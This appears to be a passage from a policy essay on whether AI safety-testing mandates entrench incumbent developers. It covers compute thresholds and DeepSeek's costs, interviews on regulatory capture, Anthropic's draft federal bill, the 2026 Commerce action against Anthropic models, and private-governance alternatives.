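DeepSeek's success also supports R Street's point that competition gives incumbents a reason to want protection, because incumbents saw a 20-month-old company match their best rivals.

Opponents of antitrust action can also cite DeepSeek. If a newcomer can match the leaders with a modest cluster, regulators have less reason to break up large technology firms or block their deals with startups. Some supporters of safety laws also want tougher antitrust enforcement, and they can't easily argue that a merger threatens a closed market if they have defended a testing mandate by saying the market is open.

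Even if incumbents wanted to hold back DeepSeek, none of the laws they could plausibly have used in 2025 covered it.

### Cheap newcomers and the compute line

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The computation for V3's main stage of training was a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. The later stages added little, using 4% of V3's chip-hours. R1 needed further computation, but this would have had to triple the total to reach even the EU threshold. The European Commission can apply its rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model powerful enough. Unless it did so, a company could have released a rival to o1 without having to test it under any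 of these laws.

A law that binds OpenAI and exempts its cheapest rival puts the burden on the incumbent, but the exemption can weaken safety. Ball judged in January 2025 that neither o1 nor R1 could yet enable truly dangerous uses, so exempting R1 carried little risk. The Decoder reports that by July 2026 the UK institute was warning that the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". An exemption that protects competition can therefore leave a dangerous model untested, unless a government tests it at public expense, as Britain and the United States did with K3.

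Testing also looks expensive next to the low cost of V3. Wilson's $235,000 package is 0.12% of the training cost of Gemini but 4.2% of V3's $5.576 million. The table compares the package and a top-price level 1 audit with three measures of what DeepSeek might spend. The middle row assumes V4-Pro cost as much per operation as V3. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the same rule its main training stage took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

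| DeepSeek's cost | $235,000 package | $600,000 audit |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training, $5.6 million | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| A run the size of V4-Pro, about $16 million | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| A year's rent on the V3 cluster, about $36 million | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The bottom row is the fairest measure of what the company could afford, and even there one audit exceeds the 1% cutoff for a negligible cost. Defenders who quote $5.6 million to show that entry has become cheap should accept that the cost of testing wouldn't be trivial for such a firm.

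Defenders of testing mandates can still hold that testing is cheap, that the laws spare small firms and that newcomers can enter, as long as developers below the threshold train cheaply and are exempt, while those above it spend so much on training that testing adds little to their costs. At V3's cost per operation, a training run at the American threshold would cost about $170 million. A $600,000 audit would add 0.35%, which a newcomer that had outgrown the exemption could afford.

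The European line separates the two groups badly. A run at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million at the same rate, and the audit would add 3.5%. V4-Pro's main training stage came within 3% of this line, and its later training could easily have pushed it over. Within 16 months, DeepSeek may have gone from a model that was clearly exempt to one that Europe presumes to be a systemic risk, while its training was still cheap. The added cost is real and falls on the kind of entrant that defenders cite, though it isn't enough to stop a company with DeepSeek's backing.

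A delay for testing would hurt a follower more than the cost of the tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader when it came out on 23 October and at least 11 points behind six weeks later. If a regulator had held the model for 30 days from that release date, Moonshot would have missed most of the period in which it could sell a nearly top-ranked model.

### Is the price of training the real barrier?

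Defenders such as Wilson blame the market's concentration on the cost of training, and Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek set out the economic argument for this in 2023. A developer pays an enormous fixed cost to train a model and then relatively little to serve each extra customer, so the firm with the most customers can spread the fixed cost most thinly. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They wanted antitrust authorities to keep the market contestable and regulators to set quality standards, including for safety, because weak competition would put less pressure on the leading firms.

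Spending since then fits their account of costs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, more than 100 times the yearly rent on DeepSeek's cluster. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford AI Index as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), which also describes a growing concentration of resources.

The number of competitors fits the idea of a natural monopoly less well, because a natural monopoly should have fewer. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese developers at the open-weight frontier when it tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025.

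The explanation may be that catching up is getting cheaper while leading is getting more expensive. The cost of matching a given level of ability halves about every eight months, by Just Security's estimate, while the cost of the largest training runs has roughly doubled each year. Leaders can also use a newcomer's published methods on far larger clusters, as Just Security points out, so cheaper training does not by itself close the gap.

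Following the leaders may be cheap partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ball noticed that V3 often claimed to be an OpenAI model, and thought DeepSeek had probably trained on OpenAI's outputs. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing the same with Anthropic's models. If the leaders block distillation, newcomers will have to pay for more of their own research, which could cost them far more than an audit.

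American export controls on advanced chips are another large barrier. Ahmed lists them, along with the crackdown on distillation, among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind. Ball expected the gap to widen as American data centres installed newer chips that Chinese firms couldn't buy. A government that wanted more newcomers at the frontier could do much more by making computing power available than by dropping a testing law.

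Critics can answer that high entry costs don't justify adding to them, and that even a small extra cost could stop a firm that can only just afford to enter. That is true, but such firms should be rare. Suppose would-be entrants' budgets are spread evenly between $400 million and $600 million, and entry takes a $500 million training run. Half can afford it. A $600,000 audit raises the requirement to $500.6 million and excludes another 0.3% of the group. If the price of a chip-hour rose from $1.50 to $3.00, the range Denain and Wu allowed for, none of them could afford to enter.

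This comparison works only for newcomers that want to lead. A follower with DeepSeek's costs spends much less on training, so the cost of testing or a month's delay is a larger part of the barrier it faces. The compute threshold that triggers testing matters more to that firm than the cost of training a frontier model.

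## Could incumbents still gain by shaping the rules?

The replies about cost, coverage and entry are all based on a law's text. But legislators usually leave a lot for officials and auditors to decide later. A firm that influences those decisions can gain even if the law has cheap tests and a generous threshold.

Suppose a law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, but doesn't specify how. Complying costs almost nothing if officials accept an automated benchmark, but if they demand a study with human participants, run the way one incumbent already runs it, that incumbent has no new expense, while a newly covered rival has to build a testing programme. A rule that only auditors with two years' experience of frontier models may do the testing also favours the developers that hired those auditors first.

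Discretion over timing can matter more than either. Suppose the entrant that spends $10 million a month and an incumbent each pay $600,000 for an audit and face an official review of up to 30 days. Suppose also that officials who know the incumbent's staff clear its model in 10 days but take all 30 over the entrant's. The extra 20 days would cost the entrant about $6.7 million, 11 times the audit fee, and nobody could have predicted this from reading the law.

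### Seventeen interviews about influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how AI companies try to influence American policy. They count something as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced an outcome against the public interest, so lobbying that leads to a good rule isn't capture.

Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The anonymous interviewees included a congressional staffer and a former one, academics, and people at American and European think tanks. Wei and colleagues approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways that companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. The six most common answers were:

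| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which risks and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university labs or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or sharing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives and engineers |
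| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting probably matters most for testing laws. A developer that publishes its own safety policy, or chooses the measure people use to judge whether a model is safe, gives legislators something to copy. SB 53 goes further by legally requiring each large developer to follow its own framework. The former staffer told Wei that companies like to argue with officials in the "technical weeds", where the companies have far more data.

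Some interviewees also worried about private bodies that do a regulator's work. Auditors go to the same events as the companies they assess, and large firms can afford to send more people to the committees that write technical standards. This matters more now than in 2024 because the leading federal bills depend on outside evaluators.

The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect the channels experts noticed, which may not be the ones that worked. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

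### Too heavy or too weak?

People use "capture" for two opposite outcomes. The entrenchment claim depends on Stigler's version, in which incumbents obtain burdensome rules that keep rivals out. In the other version, companies obtain weak rules, or none, to spare themselves trouble. The public may lose in both cases, but entrants can also easily comply with weak rules, so evidence of weak rules does not support the entrenchment claim.

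Most of the people Wei interviewed feared weak rules. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation, and laws that put the duties on a model's business users instead of its developer. Two independently brought up Mistral, which lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Mistral was an entrant, so incumbents aren't the only firms that try to weaken the rules.

Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers were not trying to protect their products through regulation because they had not yet turned them into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic now takes in billions of dollars a quarter. The other, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That is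 still a good point about firms that want to lead, but it doesn't apply to a follower that trains as cheaply as DeepSeek.

The interviews are therefore weak evidence about what incumbents want in 2026, but later events mostly support the same conclusion. California's legislators removed the audits from SB 53 and cut its maximum fine by 90% to answer opponents. In Washington, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models the way the government approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the tech industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea.

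The administration then prepared an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government early access to their models. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other tech leaders. Twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Another Lawfare article calls the cancelled order about as mild as a serious response to the risks could be.

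Spending on influence is large but harder to interpret, because lobbying totals don't show what the companies asked for. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than ever in early 2026. Silicon Valley firms also put more than $100 million into political committees with a pro-AI message, Gizmodo reports, presumably not to get stricter rules. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

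So the evidence suggests that industry influence more often leads to weak rules than to rules that burden rivals. It isn't conclusive, partly because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to say so.

A single rule can also have both effects. The former staffer suggested to Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would not have to spend more on safety, but their competitors would have to catch up. Safety advocates could rightly call such a law weak while startups rightly called it burdensome.

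### The Anthropic draft

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, drew both complaints within days. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page document with three possible titles, an empty findings section, and blanks for some penalties. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

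Hashim sets out why safety advocates thought the draft too weak:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
- To block a model, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
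- States would lose their own frontier safety laws, including SB 53 and RAISE. State legislatures and courts also couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, which Calvin thought would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures, and AI that automates AI research.

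Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection rests on the draft's 10^25 threshold, which more startups will cross as computing gets cheaper. The draft also counts later fine-tuning towards the total, as Rijo explains, so a startup that adapts a large public model might have reason to worry.

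But the draft also has a revenue test of $500 million, and its evaluations are meant for the biggest labs. For a developer just above that line with one covered model, two evaluations a year at $600,000 each would cost 0.24% of revenue. With six covered models, the share would be 1.4%, which is not negligible. If Bullock is right that self-certified auditors would undercut one another, the real price would be lower. That would weaken Sacks's criticism, at least on the cost of evaluations. Both criticisms can still be right about the draft as a whole, because Sacks objects mainly to how many firms it covers, while the safety advocates object to how little it requires of them.

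Anthropic would gain from a bill that replaced state laws and made its models hard to block, but so would every other developer, including newcomers. The low compute threshold is the main provision that could hurt smaller firms more than Anthropic. Regular outside evaluations might also add less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a rival that does little testing now. Still, the draft looks much more like an attempt to get light rules than an attempt to keep rivals out.

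Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied mainly to the safety advocates, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its policy ideas as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down.

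Cimino defended a meaningful court standard for blocking a model because the government could abuse that power, but he agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the draft's definition of catastrophic harm came from California law and that it was probably time to look at it again. These changes would mostly make the bill stricter.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was not satisfied. He thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also points out that the government's only source of information from inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab chose.

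### Why approval gives incumbents more to gain

When a law requires only transparency, a developer can publish its report and release its model even if the official in charge is slow, hostile or friendly with a competitor. If the law requires approval before release, the same official can keep the model off the market by doing nothing. Each decision therefore matters much more to the developer and to rivals who benefit from the delay. Officials also decide about one model at a time, often using information they can't publish, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful refusal from a favour to a competitor.

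The United States has come close to such a regime since June 2026 without passing a law. The executive order of 2 June asked agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework for assessing models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Heath (2026) explains in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers. A developer therefore can't check for itself whether its next model will be covered.

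Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, and initially limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely only after the administration approved the release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House denied that it had approved or disapproved the release, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

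Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls this a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for Lawfare. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't be certain which models it covered. Conner imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't claim this has happened, but if it did, the secrecy would make it very hard to prove.

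A regulator that lacks staff or clear standards also depends more on what companies tell it. Axios reports that the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon had told the government about the kind of weakness that led to the action against Anthropic. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little to gain from hurting the company. But Amazon also builds its own models, and a less friendly competitor could make the same kind of report. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which might judge such reports independently, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million.

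Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Legislation would improve on a secret framework in one way, because developers and courts could read it. But the officials who grant approval would have the same power over competition that critics fear.

In September 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) welcomed the fact that "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation". Schiff especially liked independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them of every company. A critic who follows Yandle would see the companies as "bootleggers", who support regulation because they profit from it. The largest firms may well be able to absorb the cost of monitors, but this doesn't show that they want an approval regime.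 About two weeks after Schiff's essay, Anthropic was still editing a draft that would make the government go to court to stop a release, which is very different from what an incumbent would have drafted if it hoped to hold up its rivals in an approval queue.

### When discretion hurts an incumbent

Anthropic had good reason to distrust official discretion by then. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company withdrew both models from everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days, according to War on the Rocks. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, so Anthropic could not have predicted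 it from any general threshold.

The interruption may have cost Anthropic far more than any testing law would. The company's revenue averaged about $127 million a day that quarter. If the two models brought in 1% of that, losing them for 18 days cost about $23 million, twice the deliberately high estimate given earlier for a year of audits and paperwork.

Anthropic objected that rival models carried the same risk, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the order "baffling" (Hendrix 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing a company it had been feuding with over military uses of AI. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate.

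This episode is strong evidence that incumbents can't count on discretion to protect them. Anthropic, one of the world's largest developers, lost its best products overnight. But incumbents also compete with each other, and OpenAI and Google could still serve Anthropic's customers when its models went offline. Discretion therefore seems likely to favour the firms on good terms with the government, which in June 2026 did not include Anthropic. Some customers may also have switched to foreign suppliers. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable pauses push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

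As with any delay, an incumbent that still has older models to sell can survive such a shock more easily than an entrant with only one model.

Under the court procedure in Anthropic's draft, a judge who doesn't have to defer to the department would protect a startup from officials who preferred its larger rival. Safety advocates dislike the procedure because it would slow the response to a dangerous model, which is a serious drawback.

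### Are warnings of capture a lobbying tool?

Some supporters of regulation accuse companies and investors of *reverse regulatory capture*, which means warning about regulatory capture in order to defeat rules that would cost them money. Wei and colleagues similarly question the sincerity of some corporate figures' accusations of capture, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, the firm announced that it would support candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One interviewee said many politicians took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

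Warnings of regulatory capture can be politically useful. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 study by L. Adler, which found that such talk helped to legitimise deregulating taxis and similar services in Boston.

Sacks is the obvious test case. As The Decoder notes, he is a venture capitalist, so he may profit if startups face fewer rules. He made his 2025 accusation two weeks after California enacted SB 53, whose revenue exemption he should have welcomed if startups were his main concern. The reported phone calls in May 2026 look worse, because they were the kind of private access that people worry about when they warn of capture, and he used it against a voluntary scheme.

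His October 2026 complaint fits the theory less well. He named a specific threshold and said that parts of the bill could be reasonable if they covered only frontier companies. Someone using capture purely as an excuse to oppose regulation would be unlikely to suggest how to make the bill acceptable. Congress could raise the threshold and see whether he still objected.

People with different interests give similar warnings, including Anderljung and colleagues, who argued for regulation. Conner wants Congress to regulate frontier AI but fears that a president could use control over releases to help a favoured company. The danger can be real even if an accuser has a financial interest, though that interest is a good reason to check his claims about startups.

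## Does the risk of capture argue for better design or for no mandate?

If incumbents will have some influence over any testing law, lawmakers could design the law to reduce the harm this does, or pass no law and leave safety to private arrangements. Several proposals fall in between, with private organisations doing the testing under public supervision.

### The argument for better design

The argument for designing around capture runs roughly as follows:

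1. Advanced AI could cause disasters, and a testing mandate would make them less likely.
2. Every law has vague terms, gives officials some discretion and weighs more on small firms, so these faults alone can't justify rejecting a particular law.
3. Capture varies in degree, and good design can reduce it.
4. Lawmakers should therefore reject a useful law only if the remaining capture would cancel its benefits, or if they can get a better law instead.

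Law professor Peter Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that critics often forget how many faults all laws share. He was replying to Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who all accept that AI could cause large disasters but had opposed SB 1047, the RAISE Act or state regulation in general. Salib mostly agreed with their criticisms that some terms were ambiguous, state officials had few resources, and fines would hurt startups more than large companies. But he thought these criticisms "tip easily into fully general objections" that would defeat any law. He also considered both bills unusually careful, because they exempted small developers, barred private lawsuits, capped penalties, and let developers choose their own safeguards.

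Salib goes too far on the burden for small firms. Most laws may burden small firms more than large ones, but the difference varies widely. A short public report takes some staff time, whereas a 30-day wait would cost the entrant in the earlier example about $10 million. A critic who can show the size of a particular law's burden has an objection to that law. Salib's reply works only against a critic who merely points out that the burden is unequal.

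Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University make the most developed argument that design can limit capture. In their edited book of case studies, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), they conclude that observers diagnose capture too easily and then demand that a rule be repealed instead of reformed. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often cited it as proof that the railroads captured the commission.

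*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (Moss and Carpenter), the book's conclusion, discusses a 1927 decision that later writers treated as a classic case of capture. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. A study in the book found no evidence that the stations had used improper influence. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and radio makers.

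Moss and Carpenter also offer a test for when capture justifies abolishing a rule. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the further loss that capture causes. Let η be the value that the regulation has to reach to be worth choosing over the alternative. Capture is *weak* if the regulation is still worth having:

B − K − C ≥ η

Capture is *strong* if it makes a law worth less than the alternative, so that the left side falls below η. For example, if a law has benefits of $100 million and costs of $30 million, and the alternative is worth $20 million, capture is strong only if it reduces the law's value by more than $50 million. Moss and Carpenter think that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Even strong capture may call for a new regulator instead of none. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Interior Department replaced its discredited Minerals Management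 Service.

Moss and Carpenter's optimism comes from older American agencies, whose defences against capture had developed over decades. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments on it, courts can review the result, and a White House office checks its costs and benefits. The framework under which the US government has influenced model releases since June 2026 is secret, so it lacks the most basic of these defences. Their findings therefore support a testing law with published rules more than they support official discretion of this kind.

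### The argument for no mandate

The R Street Institute prefers what it calls private ordering, in which insurers, certifiers and voluntary standards bodies do the work of a regulator. Its argument also has four main premises:

1. Developers and users understand the risks of particular models better than officials do, and can change their rules faster.
2. Several competing private bodies are harder to capture than one public regulator.
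3. A private body that gives false assurances will lose its reputation and then its customers.
4. Public rules crowd out private ones before they can grow.

An insurer might charge a developer less if its model passed certain tests, or a certifier might sell a safety mark that business customers look for. R Street points out that insurers have begun to offer policies for AI risks and that voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI already exist.

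The premise about reputation holds best when the customer also suffers the harm. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants to know whether it works, so a careless certifier would soon lose the hospital's trust. But the victims of a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer or its certifier. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private assurance that works. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites the same agencies as a warning, because their ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight.

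Insurers have a better incentive to be accurate because they pay when they misjudge a risk, but only up to the limit of the policy. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that the pool of American private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. If an AI disaster caused $100 billion of damage, an insurer with that limit would pay only 0.5%, so it would have little financial reason to demand tests that prevent damage above the limit. The developer might not care enough either, since it would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount.

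Private bodies can also entrench incumbents. Hadfield and Clark observe that large companies can pay employees to work full-time on technical standards, while small businesses often can't. If big customers then buy only certified models, a startup may face a barrier that no legislature debated and no court will review. But the startup has more ways around this barrier than around a law, because it can look for another certifier or sell to customers who don't require a certificate.

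R Street offers little evidence that public rules crowd out private ones in AI. A mandate could have the opposite effect by giving more developers a reason to hire auditors. Private ordering also depends on public law, since a developer needs much less insurance if nobody can sue it.

### Private examiners under public supervision

Ball had already designed an alternative when Salib complained that critics rarely described a better law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for slowing it down. Ball adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

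His scheme is voluntary and works in four steps:

1. A public commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may join one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer under tort law (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that other people cause by misusing its model. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of the model.
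4. The commission reviews the private bodies periodically. If it revokes a body's licence for negligence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection.

The collective penalty gives developers a reason to avoid a lenient body. Thomas doubts that it would work for small bodies, whose few members would put little pressure on one another. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified most of the leading developers, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

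Certification is optional under Ball's scheme. But a startup that can't afford it remains exposed to lawsuits from which its certified rivals are protected, and cautious customers may prefer those rivals. Ball hopes that specialised bodies would serve startups and developers of open models, which could reduce this disadvantage. SB 813, a California bill, offers a similar bargain. A state commission would license verifiers, whose approval would give developers some protection from liability.

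Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose *regulatory markets*, in which the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every covered developer must hire one of these regulators. Anthropic would be covered, so Clark has an interest in how such a system works.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this might apply to biological weapons. The government would announce when it would start licensing testing companies and when developers would have to hire one. A group of experts would then judge whether each applicant's methods justified "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would keep re-examining licensed companies and raise their requirements as methods improved. Testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency, but not by offering easier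 tests, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any company that failed to meet the public goal.

Thomas points out that the government would have to run its own tests to know whether a private regulator had met the goal, which would duplicate much of the regulator's work. Hadfield and Clark accept that the system needs well-funded public oversight. They mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which came after government inspectors had repeatedly reported that federal oversight was inadequate. They also warn that a market with very few developers can't support competing regulators.

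That warning is serious for frontier AI. If six developers divided their business equally among three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income when one left. Each regulator would need at least ten equal-sized clients, or 30 in total, to keep any client from providing more than a tenth of its income. Lawmakers could reach that number by lowering the threshold, but this would bring in the smaller firms that thresholds are supposed to protect.

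Thomas, a Harvard law student, instead proposes that Congress create a supervised self-regulatory organisation. The model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every frontier developer would have to join and would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. A new federal agency could reject or change the organisation's rules. Minor updates could take effect immediately, but the agency could suspend them.

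Thomas expects little entrenchment because frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance is "not a meaningful moat". This may be true for a firm that wants to lead, but it doesn't address followers that train as cheaply as DeepSeek. A board with a seat for every incumbent also closely resembles the arrangement Stigler warned about.

The four systems divide control and costs differently:

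| System | Who sets the standard? | Who pays? | Who could be captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | Insurers, certifiers and voluntary bodies | Developers, and customers through prices | The private bodies, by their largest clients or members |
| Ball's private governance | Private bodies with a public licence | Probably developers, perhaps with charitable money | The private bodies, by clients, and the commission, by industry or politicians |
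| Regulatory markets | Government sets the goal and private regulators choose the tests | Developers, with taxpayers funding the oversight | The private regulators, by clients, and the licensing experts, by either |
| Supervised self-regulation | A board of developers and independent directors, subject to an agency | Developers, through fees | The board, by its largest members, and the agency, by the board |

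All four options leave someone an incumbent could influence. Only private ordering lacks a public body that can remove a captured examiner.

### Reducing costs and delay

Lawmakers can also protect entrants through the details of an ordinary testing law. Lighter duties for smaller developers reduce the effect of fixed costs, and a grace period helps a firm that has just become too large to qualify for those lighter duties. For example, the law could require the firm to report serious incidents and run the most important tests immediately but give it a year to arrange an outside audit.

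A grace period leaves the public less protected while it lasts. The best newcomers trail the frontier by only a few months, so a firm with a year's grace could release a model as capable as today's best and replace it before any audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that officials could quickly exempt developers whose models pose little risk. This would help some startups that might otherwise cancel a product to avoid an audit, but a well-connected firm could also seek an exemption as a favour.

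Governments could pay for small developers' tests. Ten level 1 audits a year would cost about $6 million at the top price, but the funding wouldn't shorten any wait for testing.

A startup that sells in several countries would save money if they all accepted the same test. Four separate level 1 audits would cost up to $2.4 million, or 2.4% of a $100 million annual budget, while a single audit would cost up to 0.6%. Countries can accept the same test without adopting identical laws. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition systems, all licensed in Canada. Japan accepts the six that use statistical or data checks but not the one that uses human juries. The United Arab Emirates rejects the three that check only training data. A company can then choose a regulator that all three countries accept, and each government keeps its own goals.

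If countries share a test, a danger that it misses in one country will go unnoticed in the others. Large developers may press a reluctant government to license the regulator they already use. Poorer countries may rely on richer ones to supervise the testers, which saves them money but leaves them with little control.

The simplest remedy for delay is a time limit on official review, after which the developer may release its model. In the earlier example of officials who cleared an incumbent's model faster, a 10-day limit for everyone would have saved the entrant $6.7 million. However, an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because time ran out, or refuse a safe one to be cautious. Officials could also prolong a review by repeatedly asking for more information if each request paused the time limit. A law could allow one such pause and require a judge to approve any others,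 but developers would then have a reason to withhold documents until late in the review.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose delaying a law until software can do most of the compliance work, and they give sample wording for a law on releasing models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met several conditions. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law's scope, miss no more than 1% of those within it, and be available to every regulated firm on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train, so one test would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

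Even an accurate test could cause trouble for entrants. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. With error rates of 1%, the test would probably catch all five but also flag about ten safe models, so two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe. A startup with only one model would need a quick and cheap way to appeal.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous models may arrive before the software that can test them, in which case the law would start too late. They also warn that someone could use the test to train a model to engineer pathogens better. The Secretary's decision would also attract lobbying, since a developer that opposed the law could keep arguing that the test wasn't ready. Setting a deadline for the law to take effect would limit this, but it would remove the guarantee that compliance will be cheap.

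### Reducing incumbents' control

Auditors who depend on the developer for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Insurers, business customers, or a regulator-run fund financed by an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these alternatives yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

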